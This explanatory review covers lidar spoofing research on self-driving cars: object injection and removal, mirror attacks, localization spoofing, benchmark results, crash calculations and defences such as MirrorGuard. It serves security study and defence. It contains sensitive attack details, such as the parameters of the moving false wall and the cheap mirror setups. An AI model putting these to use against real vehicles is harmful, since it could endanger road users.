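No driving software controlled the car in the tests at 60 kilometres per hour. The team attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving, but only at 5 kilometres per hour for removal and 15 for injection. They assumed that the attacker knew the lidar's height, and they aimed at a single sensor. Commercial robotaxis may have undisclosed protections.

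### What sensor makers can change

Random timing is the protection with the fewest drawbacks. It does not reduce range, adds little delay and poses no risk to people's eyes. It makes a false car much harder to shape, but removal attacks remained largely effective in the road tests.

A stronger fingerprint would help against removal but could reduce the lidar's range. A code with more pulses is harder to match by chance, but eye-safety rules limit the total light that a lidar may emit. Sato and colleagues estimate that if the sensor divides the same energy among N pulses, its range falls to 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so a lidar that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. They suggest looking for codes that are complex but need few pulses, or using wavelengths to which the eye is less sensitive.

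Software could also look for signs of a removal attack. The high-frequency attacks fill part of the scan with randomly scattered points, which rarely happens in normal driving. Detecting this pattern could let a program warn the driving software that the sensor was unreliable in that direction. It could not restore the missing car, so the vehicle would have to slow down or rely on other sensors. Sato and colleagues propose this check in both studies but don't test it.

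Several older software defences against injection assume that an attacker can't produce enough well-placed points to imitate a car. This assumption is false for the VLP-16 but may still hold for newer lidars, where random timing disrupts the pattern of injected points. A defence that looks for badly formed objects could therefore still work alongside a better sensor.

Electromagnetic attacks need different defenses. Jin and colleagues recommend better shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference, as well as stricter industry tests, since the lidars they attacked had passed the existing ones. They also found that detectors combining camera and lidar data were mostly less affected by small distance errors, except for one that only merged the final results of the two sensors.

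### ATLAS

Physical experiments cover few detectors, most of them old. Zhang and colleagues built the *ATLAS* benchmark in 2026 to test newer ones on a large scale. They simulated attacks on 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset and ran nine detectors on the altered scans. The attacks switch on and off every 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds.

For injection, the program takes the lidar points of a real car from another Waymo scene and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead. The hardest version uses 500 to 1,000 points, well below the 4,200 in *PLA-LiDAR*. The false car either keeps its position relative to the victim or stays at a fixed place on the road. The program deletes the points behind the false car if it stands in front of a real surface, and discards the false points if it stands behind one.

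To simulate a removal attack, the program tracks a real car and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around it. The deletion rates come from Sato and colleagues' stationary tests on a fingerprinted lidar. The attack doesn't fire in some scans, with a probability taken from the road tests, and Zhang and colleagues leave those scans out of the success rate.

An injection succeeds if the detector draws a box that overlaps the false car's box by at least 0.7, and a removal succeeds if no box overlaps the real car's box by that much. The nine-lidar study used a far looser test for injection, counting any overlap, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable. The clean score in the table is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality out of 100.

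| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | Injection, hardest fixed-location setting | Removal, 20 degrees | Removal, 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
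| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The 20-degree removal rates are close to 1.00, which the simulated attack almost guarantees by deleting every point in that sector. A detector that works from a single lidar scan then has no data from which to detect the car. LoGoNet also missed the car, even though it receives camera images in which the car was still visible. It uses the images to enrich the lidar data and does not check one sensor against the other.

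The wider attack, which deletes only 90% of the points, is more informative about the detectors. With the remaining 10%, PTT still found half the cars, while CenterPoint found 23%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better clean scores resist removal better and injection worse. Across the nine detectors, the rankings for the two kinds of attack are strongly opposed (R² = 0.87). But the number of scans a detector uses separates the results more sharply than its clean score does. The four detectors that use several scans all have injection rates of at least 0.45, and the five that use one scan all have rates of at most 0.37. DSVT has nearly the best clean score but behaves like the other single-scan detectors, and CenterPoint-4f behaves like the multi-scan group despite its modest score.

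The four multi-scan detectors aren't independent evidence, either, because MSF and PTT both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes and may inherit its weaknesses. Using several scans would also help a false car at a fixed location pass as real, because its points keep appearing in the same place, as a parked car's do, and merging the scans makes it denser.

However, the newest scan matters more than the older ones. When the 40-degree removal attack began, a single altered scan hid the target from CenterPoint-4f about 47% of the time, and four altered scans hid it about 90% of the time. As soon as one clean scan arrived, the rate dropped to about 15%, even though the other three scans were still altered. The attack therefore has to be continuous.

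Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors vulnerable to injection. To show a detector more examples, developers copy the points of labelled cars from one scene and paste them into another. A pasted car can stand where a real lidar could not have seen it, or fail to block the view of whatever is behind it. A detector trained on such scenes may learn that a car-shaped group of points is a car whether or not it fits its surroundings, and a spoofed car looks much like a pasted one.

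Their other possible explanation was memory, since a detector that carries information forward might also carry errors forward. To separate the two explanations, they built a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking and added it to PHiM. The module predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, compares the prediction with the new data and filters out doubtful regions before detection starts. This early check should help if the problem is memory late in the process.

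In a test with a twentieth of the training data, the module raised the clean score from 49.0 to 54.3. It lowered removal success in all six settings, by an average of about 2 percentage points, but raised injection success in five of the six, by an average of about 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that pasted training objects are a likelier cause of the rise in injection success than accumulated errors, because the attack in this test affects only a single scan.

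This argument by elimination is weak because the module improved the detector in general, which may have become better at finding anything that looks like a car, including a false one. The memory also links neighbouring sectors within one scan rather than successive scans, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory over time. A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted cars and compare the injection rates, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

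Better detectors might score worse on injection even if their training were sound. The false cars are made of real cars' points, so a detector that recognises real cars well should recognise these too. It also draws tighter boxes, which are more likely to reach an overlap of 0.7 on both false and real cars. The same accuracy lowers its removal rate, because the benchmark counts any car without a well-placed box as hidden.

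The largest gap is between the simulation and the hardware. *ATLAS* gives the attacker a cleanly formed car, without the random errors of 10 and 35 centimetres that Sato and colleagues measured. It also assumes that an attacker can inject such a car into Waymo's lidar, which isn't on sale and which Sato and colleagues could not test. Of the seven lidars on which they measured injection, only the VLP-16 let them inject a chosen shape. The injection rates therefore describe how detectors would respond if someone could inject these points. The removal rates are better supported by experiments with newer sensors, but Zhang and colleagues agree that tests with real hardware still have to confirm the ranking of the detectors.

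### Compared with attacks on classifiers

Object injection adds points to the finished point cloud, much as a generation attack does, and object removal takes them away, much as a deletion attack does. But a false laser pulse can usually produce only one point per beam, often in place of a real one, while a generation attack has no such limit. A laser used for object removal also clears a whole sector, including the road and any other objects in it, whereas a deletion attack can pick out individual points.

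The attacker also has much less precision. Even on the VLP-16, spoofed points miss their intended positions by about 10 centimetres. The 2018 perturbation attack on PointNet moved points by about 2 centimetres at the scale of a car, which is too small to reproduce with that error. This is one reason the field has moved from carefully optimised patterns, like the 60-point attack of 2019, to crude attacks with thousands of points.

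Crude attacks don't need gradients, queries or a surrogate model, so keeping the network secret gives no protection against them. Adversarial training against small offsets is unlikely to help either. If a detector receives the complete set of points that a car would return, "car" is a reasonable reading of the cloud even if no car is there, and a person looking at the same points would probably agree.

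Distance budgets no longer serve their purpose, for the same reason. A removal attack may move a car's points by tens of metres, an enormous change by Chamfer or Hausdorff distance, and it succeeds because it moves them so far. People on the road can't see the infrared pulses, so the attack only has to evade other software, such as a program that looks for randomly scattered points or compares the lidar's objects with the camera's.

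## From a wrong detection to a crash

A detector's mistake must pass through several other programs before it can affect the car's braking or steering. Fusion software combines the detector's boxes with camera and radar data, a tracker links them from scan to scan, a predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Each can correct the mistake, pass it on or make it worse.

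In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and drew diagrams of how sensor attacks get through these steps. Each arrow in a diagram has a condition that must hold for the error to reach the next step. The conditions mostly concern how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many scans in a row contain it, and how close the false or missing object is to the car. The diagrams are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. Two experts drew each one independently and then resolved their differences, and 15 other researchers reviewed diagrams of papers they had written or knew well.

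### Combining the sensors

In most of the diagrams for lidar attacks, the error gets past fusion only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors. The table shows what four simple fusion rules would do if an attack affected only the lidar while the camera and radar worked correctly.

| Rule for braking | False object in the lidar data | Real object missing from the lidar data |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar alone decides | Brakes needlessly | Fails to brake |
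| Any sensor reports an object | Brakes needlessly | Brakes |
| All sensors report an object | Drives on | Fails to brake |
| At least two of three report an object | Drives on | Brakes |

Neither attack would work if detection required a two-out-of-three vote among the camera, lidar and radar. But if the camera misses an unlit pedestrian at night, hiding the pedestrian from the lidar is enough to outvote the radar.

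Many fusion systems are neural networks that don't follow such a clear rule. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that alters only the lidar data, in a region chosen so carefully that the lidar dominates the combined result. Fusion can also introduce new weaknesses. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used camera-lidar detector called BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, because the data from the two sensors no longer came from the same moment.

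Attackers can also target several sensors. The altered traffic cone described earlier goes undetected by both camera and lidar, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) pairs a false lidar object with a false camera image. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion, so nobody has shown whether fusion would stop the other 55.

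### Tracking and prediction

A tracker typically accepts a new object only after the detector has reported it several times, and keeps a known object for a while after the reports stop. Suppose it needs three detections in a row to accept an object and ten missed scans to drop one. At ten scans per second, an attacker must then make a false object last 0.3 seconds to have it accepted, or hide a real one for one second to have it dropped.

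Tracking therefore blocks brief attacks but can help longer, intermittent ones. If a false car appears in eight scans out of ten, the tracker fills the gaps and the planner receives a steady object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues include this effect in their diagrams, where an attack that works in fewer than 90% of scans is rated only moderately continuous, but the tracker can raise its rating to the highest level.

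An attack can also break a track without hiding the object. Using recordings from nuScenes, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby object's label between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, discarded the car along with its history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the software had no forecast of the vehicle's movement even though the detector was still reporting it.

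A false detection far from the vehicle can still cause an emergency response, because the planner acts on where objects are predicted to go. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, because a real one would return so many points. A false car further away needs fewer points. If it seems to be moving into the victim's lane, the predictor may forecast a collision and the planner may brake hard. To achieve this, the attacker has to keep the false car moving smoothly for many scans. In an earlier study they cite, sustaining a false prediction over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

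Complete driving software also contains checks that research prototypes leave out. Baidu Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict movement for nearly stationary ones. One published attack depends on a false forecast for a parked car, which Apollo would not produce. Several attacks target a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

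Even a small error can be dangerous if it gets through. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated a complete driving system in which cars share what their sensors detect. The attacker falsified the shared data instead of attacking the lidar, and kept position errors within half a metre. These errors made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. In four of ten cases, the victim car braked late, less than 1.5 seconds from a collision instead of 2.6 seconds. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, from impact.

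### A false car and an emergency stop

The mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues gives a complete example of a false object. They simulated two cars approaching a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and added false lidar points based on their outdoor measurements:

1. As the first car nears a mirror on the corner, false points appear in its path.
2. Its software treats the points as an obstacle entering the junction.
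3. The planner overrides the route and orders an emergency stop. The car brakes from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about one second.
4. The second car reacts too late and hits the first from behind.

All three mirror arrangements tested led to a collision in the simulation, although they produced about 200, 55 and 25 false points. Evidently, the false points do not need to form a dense, realistic car to cause a crash if the planner is cautious enough.

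The crash also depends on the following car. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision as long as the gap between them exceeds the distance it travels during its reaction time. At 25 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that distance is 10.4 metres. The simulated follower used a basic rule for keeping its distance, so the result shows that such a crash can happen but not how often it would in traffic.

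Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive a real car towards six mirror tiles at 8 km/h. Whenever the false object appeared, the car stopped for it. With the mirrors tilted at 30 degrees, the object appeared so late that the car braked sharply near the end of its turn. At 60 degrees, the car stopped before the turn began. In some runs the detector labelled the object only as "unknown", but the car still stopped, because Autoware treats unidentified objects as obstacles. This rule is sensible for real debris, but it makes a low-confidence false object nearly as effective as a convincing one.

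*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) ran the attack in the CARLA simulator with Autoware in control. In every attack drive without a defence, the car stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist. When another car was following, that second car crashed into the first.

Their defence, also called MirrorGuard, uses the physics of reflection. Every false point lies behind the mirror's outline as seen from the lidar, where an opaque mirror would block any direct reflection. The light also bounces off the mirror twice, so one that reflects 90% of the light returns at most 81% of the normal signal. The program looks for large flat surfaces, holds back for a few scans the points that seem to lie behind them, and deletes those that fit the pattern.

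On nine recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the false vehicle's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. It takes 59 milliseconds per scan on average, fast enough for a lidar that produces ten scans per second. In the simulator, it prevented every stop and crash caused by the original attack. It covers only flat, stationary mirrors that create false objects, not mirrors that hide real obstacles.

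### A hidden pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour

In the road tests described earlier, the laser used by Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away, its approximate braking distance at 60 km/h. For a speed v and a constant deceleration a,

braking distance = v² / 2a

Stopping within 20 metres from 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, requires a deceleration of 6.9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car keeps moving at full speed during its reaction time, while the software confirms the object and the brakes take hold. The table shows the speed at impact for several assumed reaction times if the pedestrian is in the car's path and the software first detects them at 20 metres.

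| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 20.0 m | 0 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 8.3 m | 28.3 m | 39 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 16.7 m | 36.7 m | 55 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 25.0 m | 45.0 m | 60 km/h |

A car that reacts in half a second cannot brake in time to avoid a collision if the attack lasts until the car is 28 metres from the pedestrian. On the Horizon, the lidar without a fingerprint, the laser hid the pedestrian at closer range than that. On the fingerprinted AT128, it hid the pedestrian in every scan only until 40 metres. A car that reacted within a second could still have stopped from there if its detector then saw the pedestrian reliably, but the detector often failed to do so even without an attack.

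With the Horizon, tracking would probably not have prevented the collision. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to get from 70 metres to 20 metres from a pedestrian, so a tracker that keeps lost objects for one second would have dropped the pedestrian before the car had covered that distance. If the tracker needed three detections in a row to accept an object, it might also have been slow to pick the pedestrian up again, because the detector still missed them in 85% of scans between 10 and 20 metres.

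The collision was calculated rather than observed. No driving software controlled the car in the road tests, and a camera or radar might have detected the pedestrian in time.

Sato and colleagues caused a real collision at low speed. A small test vehicle running Autoware drove towards an inflatable model the size of an SUV. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short. With the attack, its display showed that it had switched from following an object to driving forward, and it hit the inflatable at no more than 5 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle with the braking performance assumed above and a reaction time of half a second can stop in less than a metre, so the laser had to keep the inflatable hidden almost until contact.

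They also made the vehicle stop at a false wall after it had accelerated to 15 km/h, and kept it there as long as the attack continued. Both tests used the older VLP-32c lidar and a program that finds obstacles by grouping nearby points instead of using a neural network. The tests confirm that a lidar attack can control what a complete driving system does, but the software was simpler than the detectors in most of this research.

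### Making a car lose its own position

Cars also use lidar to work out where they are. Scan matching lines up each new scan with earlier scans or a stored map and calculates how far the car has moved. A car that misjudges its position may steer out of its lane even if it detects every object correctly. According to an analysis cited in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road or 0.74 metres on a motorway can be enough.

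Position errors can also affect how the software interprets other traffic. Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre, and in one case the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used a laser to cause errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a lane, in three common positioning programs. Earlier attacks had worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, because a street with many walls and corners gives the software enough correct matches to outweigh the false ones.

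Nagata and colleagues overcame this by injecting a false wall, either flat or corner-shaped, that keeps moving. Matching software usually ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, with a limit of perhaps 1 metre. The false wall moves from 1 metre away to 50 metres away in five seconds, or 0.98 metres between scans at ten scans per second. This is just under the limit, so the software doesn't reject the wall, and each scan adds a further error in the same direction.

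The researchers simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three routes and counted a position error of at least 3 metres as a success. The moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. In an indoor test with a real laser and a VLP-16 lidar, the moving wall succeeded nearly every time against three positioning programs. Each program processed the recorded data 100 times with different random settings, so these were not 100 separate attacks. The attacker needs to know the lidar's scan pattern, and the attack would be much harder on sensors with random timing.

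Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with estimates from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser can't affect. If the direction or speed differs too much, the software ignores the lidar and relies on the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the attacks' effects. They tested it only against attacks that cause abrupt errors. An attacker who knew about the check might try to shift the car's estimated position slowly enough to avoid an alarm, but that would give GPS and other sensors more time to correct the error.

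In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid landmarks instead of adding false ones. They found the places a matching network relied on most and covered them with black cloth that absorbs the lidar's infrared light. In one physical test, covering a single place increased a network's error from 0.13 to 5.95 metres because the network estimated that the car had barely moved. The team had chosen a vulnerable stretch of road in advance and estimated the car's position from lidar alone.

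The effect on complete driving software was much smaller. Autoware uses a statistical matching method instead of a neural network, and also receives GPS and inertial data. When Lao and colleagues deleted six regions from its lidar data at a crossroads, the position error was 0.28 metres at one point and 0.5 metres at the next. The 0.5-metre error exceeds the limit for an ordinary road only if it is sideways, because an error along the lane would not take the car out of it. The heading was also wrong by 2.87 degrees, which would add half a metre of sideways error over 10 metres of driving. After the car left the area, GPS gradually corrected its estimated position.

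### How serious the threat is

Sato and colleagues regard lidar spoofing as a realistic danger because robotaxis already drive on public roads and an attacker can buy many commercial lidars and study them in private. Having several lidars may not protect a car, because manufacturers try to avoid overlapping beams and usually only one sensor covers each area. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their equipment on a public road. Yahia and colleagues' mirrors are far simpler and cost about 60 dollars.

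There are also good reasons to consider the threat minor. The laser system is expensive, and in the road tests it stood 2 metres from the lane, where passers-by would see it. Commercial cars combine several kinds of sensor. Sato and colleagues also informed companies working on highly automated cars before publishing, so some companies may have added protections.

An attacker can also use simpler sabotage, such as throwing a rock at a car or leaving a real obstacle in its path. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe earlier work in which ordinary objects in carefully chosen places made a planner brake or take a detour, without any false sensor data. Sato and colleagues reply that an attack on the lidar could damage the reputation of self-driving cars in a way that a thrown rock would not. That may give some attackers a motive to target the lidar, but it doesn't make the attack easier.

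These arguments apply more strongly to false objects than to hidden ones. Someone who only wants to stop a car has little reason to build a laser system. Hiding a pedestrian is more worrying, because few simple forms of sabotage would make a car hit a person it would otherwise have avoided. A camera and radar should help most against this kind of attack, but the high-speed tests included neither.

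If cars slowed down at signs of a removal attack, as Sato and colleagues suggest, an attacker could still hold up traffic, but a collision would be less likely and less severe.

### Incidents and vehicle rules

Researchers carried out all of the attacks described here, and none of these studies documents a malicious lidar attack on a public road. Because the studies are experiments rather than accident records, they cannot rule out that one has happened. Investigators might also have trouble recognising an attack. A mirror leaves only genuine reflections of the car's own laser in the data, and the scattered points left by a removal attack would be useful evidence only if the car had stored its raw scans.

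Vehicle rules deal with sensor manipulation mainly by requiring manufacturers to manage risk. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires car makers in the countries that apply it to operate a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and monitor attacks after sale. Its list of threats includes manipulating the data a sensor collects, and gives the example of holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not set a minimum standard for resistance to lidar spoofing.

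ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, describes how to do this kind of risk assessment. One of its methods rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. By those criteria, an attack with a roadside mirror would rate as far easier than one with a laser that tracks a moving car. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety risks from errors in a vehicle's AI systems. Both documents set out processes for manufacturers to follow but let them choose the specific protections, such as random pulse timing or a comparison with the camera.
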